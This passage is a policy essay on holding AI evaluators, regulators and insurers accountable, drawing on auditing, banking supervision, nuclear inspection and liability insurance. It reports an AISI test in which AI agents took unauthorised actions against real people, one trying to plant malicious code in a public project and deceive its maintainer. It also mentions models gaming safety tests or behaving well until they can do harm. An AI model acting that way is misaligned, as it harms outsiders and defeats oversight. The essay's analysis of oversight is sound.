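Evaluators could build a more useful record from more frequent events, such as near misses, in which a safeguard fails but nobody suffers serious harm. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as disasters, so that each system the careful evaluator clears has a 10% chance of one, and each system the careless evaluator clears has a 50% chance. After ten clearances, the careful evaluator has about a 7% chance of having cleared three or more systems with near misses, and the careless one about 95%. Ten clearances would then usually be enough to tell them apart.

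Judging evaluators by near misses works only if near misses and disasters have similar causes. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage might produce no near misses. Companies would also have to report near misses, and those that monitor their models closely will find more of them than those that don't. Counting reports could therefore make the best-monitored systems, and the evaluators that cleared them, seem the worst.

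Evaluators can also publish probabilities for events that outsiders can check, such as someone breaking a particular safeguard, and receive Brier scores, as the volunteers in the forecasting tournament did. For a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), and lower scores are better.

Suppose an evaluator believes the chance of a break is 30%. Shading that estimate in either direction worsens the score it can expect:

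| Stated chance | Score if the safeguard breaks | Score if it holds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reporting 10% to reassure the developer hurts an evaluator's score as much as reporting 50% to play safe. A single score depends mostly on luck, but the tournament gave its forecasters 137 questions in ten months, so an evaluator could have a meaningful record within a year or two.

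Easy questions can make that record look better than it is. If one safeguard in ten breaks, an evaluator that answers "10%" every time will average a score of 0.18 without examining anything. A fair comparison therefore sets evaluators against each other on the same questions, or sets an evaluator against that simple guess. Scoring also helps little with direct forecasts of disaster. When the true risk is 1%, an evaluator that says 5% will on average score only about 0.003 worse than one that says 1%. Even if both forecast the same systems, it would take roughly 100 to 150 forecasts to show which was better, or about 17 to 25 years at six systems a year. Skill at predicting broken safeguards may not carry over to predicting catastrophes, but outsiders can at least measure it.

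### Cotra's case for public evidence

Outsiders can judge an evaluator without waiting for an event to test its conclusions if they can examine its reasoning. In September 2026 Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, because there are no settled methods for studying whether humans could lose control of AI. For example, a model may do well on tests of its behaviour only because its training taught it to game them. An accountant can certify that a company followed an accepted standard, but this field doesn't have one. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for inventive ways to test them.

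With publication, readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements. Incompetent or overly friendly evaluators would be easier to spot. Publication would also bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but would gain much less from faster progress than AI companies' staff would. Companies could also learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons.

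When the evidence is public, critics can expose a bad argument before anyone gets hurt. Public evidence also helps a careful evaluator that was unlucky, because readers can see that its reasoning was sound given what it knew.

However, there are good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and test questions lose their value if developers train models on them. Anthropic removed details from METR's assessment, saying they might help competitors speed up. A report detailed enough for companies to copy one another's safety methods may also help them copy ways of making models more capable. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary and that evaluators have limited time. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which she cites as a good example, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

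Langenbucher proposes that AI auditors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and issue only a compact certificate or score for each system. This would protect most secrets while letting experts criticise the methods. But experts couldn't check whether the auditor had applied the methods properly to a particular system, which is where METR found many of its disagreements with Anthropic. Scored predictions could partly make up for this, because an evaluator can publish a probability while keeping its reasons confidential. If even the probability is sensitive, the evaluator could deposit a dated copy with a regulator and publish it later.

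### Firms with no name to lose

A new audit firm has no reputation to protect, so Langenbucher warns that it may rationally be lenient. Suppose a start-up and an established firm each expect $1 million of future business from a developer and see a 40% chance of losing it if they object. Each also sees a 2% chance of a false clearance being exposed, which would cost the start-up its entire business, worth $3 million, and the established firm $100 million of work for other clients. Neither faces a penalty for false alarms. The expected cost of objecting is then $400,000 for either firm, while the expected cost of a false clearance is $60,000 for the start-up and $2 million for the established firm.

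Objecting would cost either firm an expected $400,000. Clearing an unsafe system would cost the start-up an expected $60,000, so it would never object. The same mistake would cost the established firm $2 million, so that firm would object whenever it thought the system was more than 20% likely to be unsafe.

The established firm's advantage may be smaller than this suggests. It earned its reputation by checking accounts, and its tax and audit clients may not care if it misjudges a chatbot. It may also hope to sell the developer consulting services, which would give it more to lose by objecting. Some start-ups will be strict because they want to build a reputation. That strategy works only if customers can recognise good work before the start-up runs out of money, and a public record of scored predictions would help them do so.

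A firm with a bad record can also change its name, as ChuoAoyama did when it became Misuzu in 2006. To prevent evaluators from escaping their records this way, the record would have to follow the people who sign the reports as well as the firm. Audit partners in Japan sign in their own names, which let Skinner and Srinivasan see that clients who left the firm had also stopped using the same individual auditors.

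## Regulators and government inspectors

A public regulator has few clients to lose, because the companies it oversees usually can't choose a different regulator. It can often demand documents, enter premises and block a product, whereas an invited evaluator has to ask the company. In the decision model, the regulator's expected loss from annoying a company (rV) is close to zero, so it lacks a private auditor's main reason for keeping quiet.

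Government regulators sometimes depend on industry money. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly half of its budget from company fees. But a drug maker that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its application to a more lenient American agency. A regulator that wrongly clears a product faces mostly political consequences, because the law usually protects it from lawsuits by the people who were hurt.

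### Why people can rarely sue a regulator

Americans can sue their federal government when its employees are negligent, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that calls for judgement about public policy. The exception applies even if the official abused that discretion. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court extended it to the daily supervision of a bank. Federal regulators had helped choose new managers for a Texas savings bank and advised them on running it, and the bank turned out to be insolvent. Its former chairman and largest shareholder sued for $100 million but recovered nothing.

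The protection does not cover mandatory steps, which officials have no discretion to skip. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine argued that officials had licensed it without the test data their own rules required, and the Supreme Court let the case proceed. An American regulator can therefore be liable for omitting a required test, but not for judging the results badly. This gives an agency a reason to follow required procedures, but also a reason to write few binding rules for itself.

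Germany reached a similar position by another route. In 1979 its highest civil court allowed depositors to claim damages for negligent bank supervision. Parliament responded in 1984 with a law under which supervisors act only in the public interest, so they owe no duty to individual depositors. The same principle now protects BaFin, the federal financial supervisor. Before Wirecard collapsed in 2020, BaFin had temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on its accounts. German courts still rejected investors' claims against BaFin, although its president lost his job in 2021. TÜV Rheinland had less protection in the breast implant cases, because German medical device law is partly meant to protect patients.

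Defenders of immunity compare regulators with judges, who have even more of it. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune from suit for approving the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl at her mother's request, without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The usual justification is that every trial has a loser, and a judge who feared lawsuits would favour whichever side was more likely to sue. Regulators could face the same pressure. If only injured people could sue, a regulator would have a reason to refuse too much. If rejected companies could sue as well, it might give way to those with the best lawyers. Taxpayers would also pay the damages, so lawsuits might do little to make individual officials more careful.

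The comparison with judges is weaker when it comes to correcting mistakes. A judge normally hears both sides in public and gives reasons, and the loser can appeal. A regulator deciding whether to approve a product hears mostly from the company that wants approval. The people a mistaken approval will hurt often don't know the decision is being made, and they can't appeal it years later when they fall ill. Immunity is easier to defend when a regulator publishes its reasons and lets outsiders contest them.

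### Blame for approvals and blame for delays

Doctors can often identify the victims of a harmful medicine that a regulator approved, but people who die because it delayed a good one look like ordinary victims of their disease. The FDA's most celebrated decision was its refusal in the early 1960s to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who held it up, and Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

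Uneven blame can greatly reduce the risk an official will accept. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people if it is safe and kill 1,000 if it is not. The regulator should hold it back only if it is more likely than not to be unsafe. But if the public blames the regulator for 90% of the deaths an unsafe drug causes and only 2% of the deaths a delay causes, a regulator that wanted only to avoid blame would hold back the drug if it had more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe.

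Patients can reduce this bias by making delays visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency went on to create quicker routes to approval. These routes can also be abused. In 2021 the FDA used one to approve Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. Three advisers resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with the manufacturer, Biogen, which has since abandoned the drug. The same agency can be too strict with one product and too lenient with another, depending on who is following its decisions.

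A regulator with power to block AI models might be less cautious than Schmidt's remark suggests. A developer knows which launch a regulator has delayed, has the money to publicise the delay, and can warn politicians that foreign competitors will get ahead. The victims of an AI accident may be scattered and unable to tell which model harmed them. Regulators could therefore face more blame for delaying a model than for approving one that causes everyday harms. A catastrophe that everyone could trace to one model would reverse this, but probably only after it had happened.

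### The same banks under two supervisors

A regulator's strictness is hard to measure because different regulators usually oversee different companies. American banking is an exception. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, with an exam every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State and federal examiners apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme trouble).

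*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that different examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The examiners took turns on a fixed rotation, so a bank in difficulty could not choose the more lenient one. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part.

| Banks | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
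|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the Fed | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| Shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

On average, a bank's rating worsened whenever federal examiners came and recovered when state examiners followed. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal supervision, but they did not lend less. These effects were small, at 3% to 5% of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter under a federal supervisor. Still, they suggest that the stricter examinations gave banks corrective feedback.

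None of this shows which supervisor was right, since federal examiners could have been raising false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the banks. The gap in ratings was larger in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. For individual banks, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank". This result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that a supervisor has rated 4 or 5, though the researchers tried to allow for earlier ratings. States also differ in many ways that the rotation doesn't control for. In the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, the researchers wrote only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective, whereas in the 2013 manuscript they had written that it does.

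The study tested three explanations for the states' leniency. The best supported is that state supervisors worry about the local economy. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half, so state supervisors were most forgiving when banks were most likely to be in trouble. A shortage of skill also seems to have mattered, since states that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Having more examiners per bank made no clear difference.

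The third explanation was corruption, including the hope of a job in banking, and the researchers found no support for it. Examiners in the lenient states were less likely to move into finance, the opposite of what the evidence on patent examiners would suggest. Agarwal and colleagues treat such moves as a sign that an examiner is good. But the rate of these moves has to serve as a measure of both skill and the temptation of a banking job, so a larger effect of skill could hide a real effect of temptation.

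Fees are harder to rule out as a reason for state supervisors' leniency. State supervisors charge banks in proportion to their assets, while the Fed and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. State supervisors were especially lenient with large banks, which pay the most. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch to a national charter, which could also explain the leniency.

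State regulators disputed the study, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on an early version. According to the article *Sumit Agarwal*, one of the regulators' main concerns was that two of the four researchers worked in the Fed system. This affiliation could have influenced how the researchers interpreted the gap, but it does not explain why the gap exists in the records.

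The rotation itself seems to have weakened supervision. Before it began, both supervisors oversaw each bank every year. When they started to alternate, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks, but the banks held slightly less capital. This matters for governments that want several overseers for AI, because a strict evaluator that takes turns with a lenient one sees only half of the models, whereas it could object to any of them if the two reviewed every model together.

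### Inspectors who work on site

Supervisors who visit once a year may see what a bank has prepared for them. In the rotation study, banks began to adjust their expenses, profits and bad loans in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. Such preparation is harder when inspectors are there every day. Supervisors have worked inside the largest American banks for decades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. METR's team at Anthropic follows a similar model but, unlike nuclear inspectors, has no legal right to be there. Federal rules require a nuclear plant's owner to give inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

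A resident inspector learns what a normal day looks like, which repairs keep being postponed and which engineers answer candidly. But familiarity can make a defect seem normal. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the site. A few months before the discovery, the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced officials. The inspectors on site did not make that decision, so officials can evidently become sympathetic to a company without working at its plant.

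The best-known inquiry into this problem at a bank supervisor followed the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised many of Wall Street's largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim reported that managers relied on consensus and layers of vetting, which watered down examiners' findings. He also found that examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted a superior. Such fear can silence even an examiner who has no sympathy for the bank. It resembles the pressure on junior auditors, whose firms penalize them when their suspicions come to nothing.

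Beim wanted examiners to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses, and to monitor the banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination. He did not recommend keeping examiners at a distance. He said that nothing had been off limits to his team, and that they felt free to be frank because the report was to stay internal. That secrecy also meant that outsiders could not ask whether the New York Fed had acted on the report. Beim and the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, both testified at a US Senate hearing, *Senate Hearing 113-570* (2014), two months after the press published recordings that a dismissed examiner had made inside the New York Fed.

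The usual safeguard against familiarity is rotation. The NRC limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. Senior American bank examiners must also wait a year before they can work for a bank they have recently overseen. Rotation means that inspectors spend more of their time learning. If an inspector needs a year to learn how a plant works, that year takes up a seventh of a seven-year posting but half of a two-year one. AI companies change their methods so quickly that old knowledge soon goes out of date, which favours short postings, but there may be too few specialists to replace those who move. Rotation also doesn't stop superiors from softening a report. An agency could address that by keeping each examiner's original findings on file, with the name of whoever changed them and the reason.

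### Government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded but lacks a regulator's powers. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, learn of incidents or get a response when it disagrees with a company about safety. The government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but in November 2026 the committee still listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's rules. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began with voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024.

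An institute without a right of access depends on developers much as a nonprofit evaluator does, so rV is no longer close to zero. An adviser can also avoid blame more easily than a regulator can. If a model that AISI has tested causes harm, the institute can say that it never approved the release, and ministers can say that they relied on the institute's expertise. The committee wants the government to make decisions about acceptable risk, which would at least settle who should answer for them. If the government could block a release, it would then face the pressures that the FDA faces.

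Ministers can also decide what an institute looks for. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The government told Parliament that these had always been the team's priorities, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Four months later the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also removed "Safety" from his institute's name, and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

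An agency can change its name without changing any of its tests. But political pressure of this kind mainly reduces the chance of finding a fault, because staff have little reason to look for problems that their minister has placed outside their remit. Commercial pressure has more effect on whether they report what they find.

People move between these institutes, the governments above them and the companies they test. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a job at Anthropic that the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes as a global lobbying role. He intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In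 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs another committee of MPs, called this "a clear conflict of interest". None of these cases shows that anyone at either institute went easy on a company. But staff can see from them that a career in government can lead to a job at an AI company, and the prospect of such a move was enough to affect the patent examiners.

### When the overseer causes the danger

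In July 2026 AISI's own testing put outsiders at risk. It was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

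The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It says it stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the tests for such behaviour in real time. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so the agent incorrectly assessed them as impossible to complete within the rules.

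The institute investigated itself. It published a summary and a technical report, told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and contacted others affected. It continued to examine the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved, and planned an independent review by METR. It was still working out the scope of that review with METR when it published its account. An overseer that chooses its own reviewer and negotiates what the reviewer may examine is in the same position as a developer that does so. METR and AISI also belong to the same small profession and might hesitate to criticise a practice both have used. AISI describes its settings as common in frontier evaluations.

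AISI deserves credit for publishing numbers and errors that embarrassed it. It also describes the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The institute did learn something important about the models, but it did so by exposing strangers to a risk they had not agreed to.

Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since AISI is supposed to help others test AI safely, this was a serious criticism of the government's own experts, though Narayan did not put it that way. The statement described live monitoring of tests and tighter limits on internet access, but announced no penalty for anyone. On the same day, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to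 AISI's director that the institute had left a request to meet MPs unconfirmed for almost two months. The request was about jobs, not the incident. AISI appeared before Byrne's committee on 13 October, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The usual case for immunity is that it lets officials judge other people's products without fear. That hardly applies to an accident like this one, because AISI was running a hazardous experiment of its own. American law makes a similar distinction. In *Gaubert*, the Supreme Court noted that an official who crashes a car on government business is not exercising the kind of discretion that the discretionary function exception protects. A government might reply that choosing how realistic to make a security test is a matter of policy. But it could still promise in advance to compensate anyone a test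 injures, without making its evaluators more afraid to criticise a model.

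## Insurers and people exposed to the harm

A commercial insurer sells a promise to cover harm caused by somebody else's system, and pays if it has judged the system too favourably. A government that promised to compensate anyone injured by its tests would instead be insuring its own work.

### How an insurer oversees a developer

Suppose an AI developer wants insurance for up to $100 million a year in court-ordered damages. The insurer first assesses what the developer's models can do, who uses them and how the developer guards against misuse. It can hire an outside evaluator to help. If the insurer puts the chance of a full $100 million claim at 2% a year, it expects to pay an average of $2 million a year, and might charge a $3 million annual premium to cover those claims, its costs and a profit.

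The insurer can also attach conditions to a policy. It might refuse to cover a developer that tests dangerous models on machines with internet access, or offer a $1 million discount for isolating those machines if that would halve the chance of a claim. It usually leaves the developer to pay the first part of any loss, so that the developer still loses money in an accident. It monitors the developer during the year and can raise the price at renewal. If somebody is hurt, the insurer investigates and may refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's conditions.

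Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers, including research and dealings with public regulators. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

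People who sue an insured developer don't need to show that the insurer misjudged the developer, as they would if they sued an auditor, because the insurer has already agreed to pay. Overestimating the risk also costs the insurer money, because a developer that it overcharges can buy from a competitor. In theory, an insurer therefore does best by basing its price on its true estimate of the risk, much as a forecaster does best under the Brier score by reporting an honest probability.

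Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work unless courts hold developers liable. A developer that never has to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance, and any insurer it had would have no reason to prevent that harm.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that insurers replace the independent verification organisations that several American bills would create. Developers would usually choose and pay those organisations, so they could shop for a lenient one. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that it could do this without knowing which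 models are safe. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year, but a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would require a new assessment.

A developer could shop for a lenient insurer too, but an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. As support, Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil argues that the tests remain rigorous because buyers want safe products, since they are usually the people a product might hurt. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so customer demand would do less to keep tests of AI rigorous.

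Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates vehicles. The institute's engineers don't pay for accidents, but the insurers do. An AI evaluator could work for an insurer in the same way. It would then lose business by giving inaccurate assessments, whereas an evaluator that works for a developer may lose business by giving unwelcome ones.

Weil's third example is nuclear power. Insurers refused to cover American reactors until the government intervened with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which led them to form pools that covered the reactors before any had melted down. This is a good precedent for pricing a risk without a history of accidents, but a weaker one for preventing accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, although operators already had liability insurance from a company that, Trout notes, made serious efforts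 to monitor them. Nobody can know whether there would have been more accidents without that company.

After the accident, the operators set up a mutual insurer, which its customers own, and a body to inspect one another's plants. Only members of the inspection body can buy the insurer's policies, and the body's inspections affect their premiums. Trout thinks mutual insurers are usually better at preventing losses, because the customers who take precautions also keep the savings.

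Weil compares developer-paid verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that approved bad debt before the 2008 financial crisis. But some insurers with their own money at stake also backed complex financial products. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* quotes an OECD report that says the insurers' guarantees raised the products' credit standing and made them more attractive to investors. An insurer that doesn't understand a risk can help spread it and also lose a lot of money on it. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

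### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

People may take less care once an insurer has agreed to pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do about safety only limits the extra risk that insurance creates. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of an accident each year without insurance and a 4% chance with it. If the insurer's inspections reduce the chance to 3%, the public is still less safe than if the company had never bought the policy.

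Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition encourages prevention. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge a lower premium because it didn't pay for the work. A developer might already have been careless before it bought insurance, for instance because it could never pay for the worst harm it might cause. Insurance would then do less to reduce the developer's care, and an insurer would have more room to increase it.

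Insurance against cyber-attacks is a discouraging precedent for insuring AI. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, report that insurers instead relied mainly on questionnaires, which can't reveal whether a company has set up its encryption badly. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so better security didn't lower them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

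Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have similar trouble. Companies have good reason to hide AI failures, and data soon becomes outdated as models change. Insurers may also avoid recording how an incident happened, because people suing their customer could obtain the records. Trout describes a worse problem, in which insurers provide lawyers who help companies hide damaging information, reducing claims without reducing harm. Clearer and stricter liability would limit this practice.

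Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence that insurance can reduce harm. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American petrol stations to show that they could pay to clean up leaks from their tanks, and some states created funds to subsidise the cost. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that ending one state's fund and switching to private insurance reduced costly leaks there by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks before they leaked.

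The comparison was between private insurance and a state fund that, according to Cato Institute researchers, did not charge tank owners according to risk. It therefore doesn't show whether insured companies are safer than uninsured ones, which is the question Abraham and Schwarcz ask. An insurer can also learn a lot about a tank's risk from its age and construction, whereas nobody yet knows which features of an AI model predict a serious accident.

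An insurer that can't price a risk precisely can still require particular precautions. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's business would make rapid expansion more expensive, though it would not reward one developer for being more careful than another of the same size.

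### Losses larger than the insurer

An insurer's incentives are weakest for the largest losses, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of capital and covers a single developer. Each year there is a 2% chance of an accident that does $200 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion.

| Event | Yearly chance | Expected harm to everyone | Insurer's expected payment |
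|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million accident | 2% | $4 million | $4 million |
| $100 billion catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Both | | $104 million | $5 million |

The insurer would pay for less than 5% of the total expected harm and only 1% of the expected harm from the catastrophe, so a premium based on its own payments would leave out the rest. Suppose the developer can afford only one of two precautions, one that halves the chance of the smaller accident or one that halves the chance of the catastrophe. The first would save the insurer $2 million a year and the second $500,000. The insurer would therefore offer a discount four times as large for the first, although the second would prevent 25 times as much harm.

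Losses can also exceed an insurer's capital when many customers have accidents at once. Suppose an insurer with $100 million of capital sells $10 million policies to 100 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer will almost never face the 11 claims in one year that would bankrupt it. If all 100 businesses rely on the same model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion, which it couldn't pay. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases.

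Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks, and that an insurer facing such a risk has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal therefore relies on insurance only for harms that private capital can cover. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public overseers would monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect. But those overseers would need the technical expertise that the rest of the proposal is meant to let the government do without.

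### Weil's remedies for the largest losses

Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes. If five developers could each pay $10 billion, $50 billion would be available to cover a judgment instead of $10 billion, and each developer would have a reason to worry about the others' safety. American nuclear operators have had a similar duty since the law changed in 1975. Trout notes that they still formed no mutual or effective system of self-policing until after Three Mile Island, when they also began to pay premiums in advance. The possibility of having to pay after a rare accident was apparently too remote to change their behaviour.

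A public backstop could pay for losses beyond what insurers can cover. Under American terrorism insurance law, for example, the government shares the cost of extreme attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. A backstop would help victims, but taxpayers' money gives insurers no more reason to be strict. If developers paid nothing for the backstop, or all paid the same rate, it could weaken their incentives much as the fuel-tank funds did. Another way to raise money is to sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster occurs. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes these bonds for extreme AI risks.

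Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. In the example above, the catastrophe's expected harm is $100 million a year. If the same careless practice also has a 5% chance each year of causing a near miss, damages of $2 billion per near miss would make the developer bear that expected harm (5% of $2 billion is $100 million). A company that could never pay $100 billion might be able to pay $2 billion, and would do so before any catastrophe occurred.

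However, a court would have to estimate how close the developer had come to disaster. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the correct award would be $200 million, and experts could easily disagree about the chance by more than a factor of ten. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses. An insurer would share the developer's incentive to prevent them only if its policy covered punitive damages.

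Weil's final argument is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. Weakened safeguards and poor containment led to the Hugging Face breach, and similar failures could contribute to a much worse accident. If Weil is right, an insurer that cares only about its own $1 billion may still require the right precautions. This is plausible for containment and security, but less so for a danger with no smaller version, such as a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

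### The market in 2026

Most American insurers are trying to avoid AI risk rather than oversee it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion that would cover "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers have secured the option to exclude AI but have not yet used it.

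Many existing policies cover AI by default because their writers didn't think to mention it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. Some losses had explicit cover, some fell under older policies that don't mention AI, and insurers were excluding others. An insurer that unknowingly covers an AI system could lose money on it but has had no reason to examine it.

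Blanket insurance exclusions do not encourage AI companies to be more careful, because they treat careful and careless companies alike. An insurer that refuses to cover a safe system loses only the profit on that policy, but covering an unsafe one could cost it many times as much. Insurers therefore have reason to refuse nearly everyone.

The insurance cover available is small compared with the possible losses. CSIS puts the limits at up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and up to $50 million from the AI Underwriting Company. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a business owns to insure itself. A captive that keeps all the risk gives no outsider a reason to check the developer.

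A few insurers tie cover to an assessment of the system. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Under its standard product, Munich Re and the customer agree on a target for accuracy or error rates, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Munich Re is therefore making a claim that anyone can check, and it loses money if the claim is wrong. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. Beazley, another insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before covering them. This is closer to the questionnaires that worked poorly in insuring against cyber-attacks.

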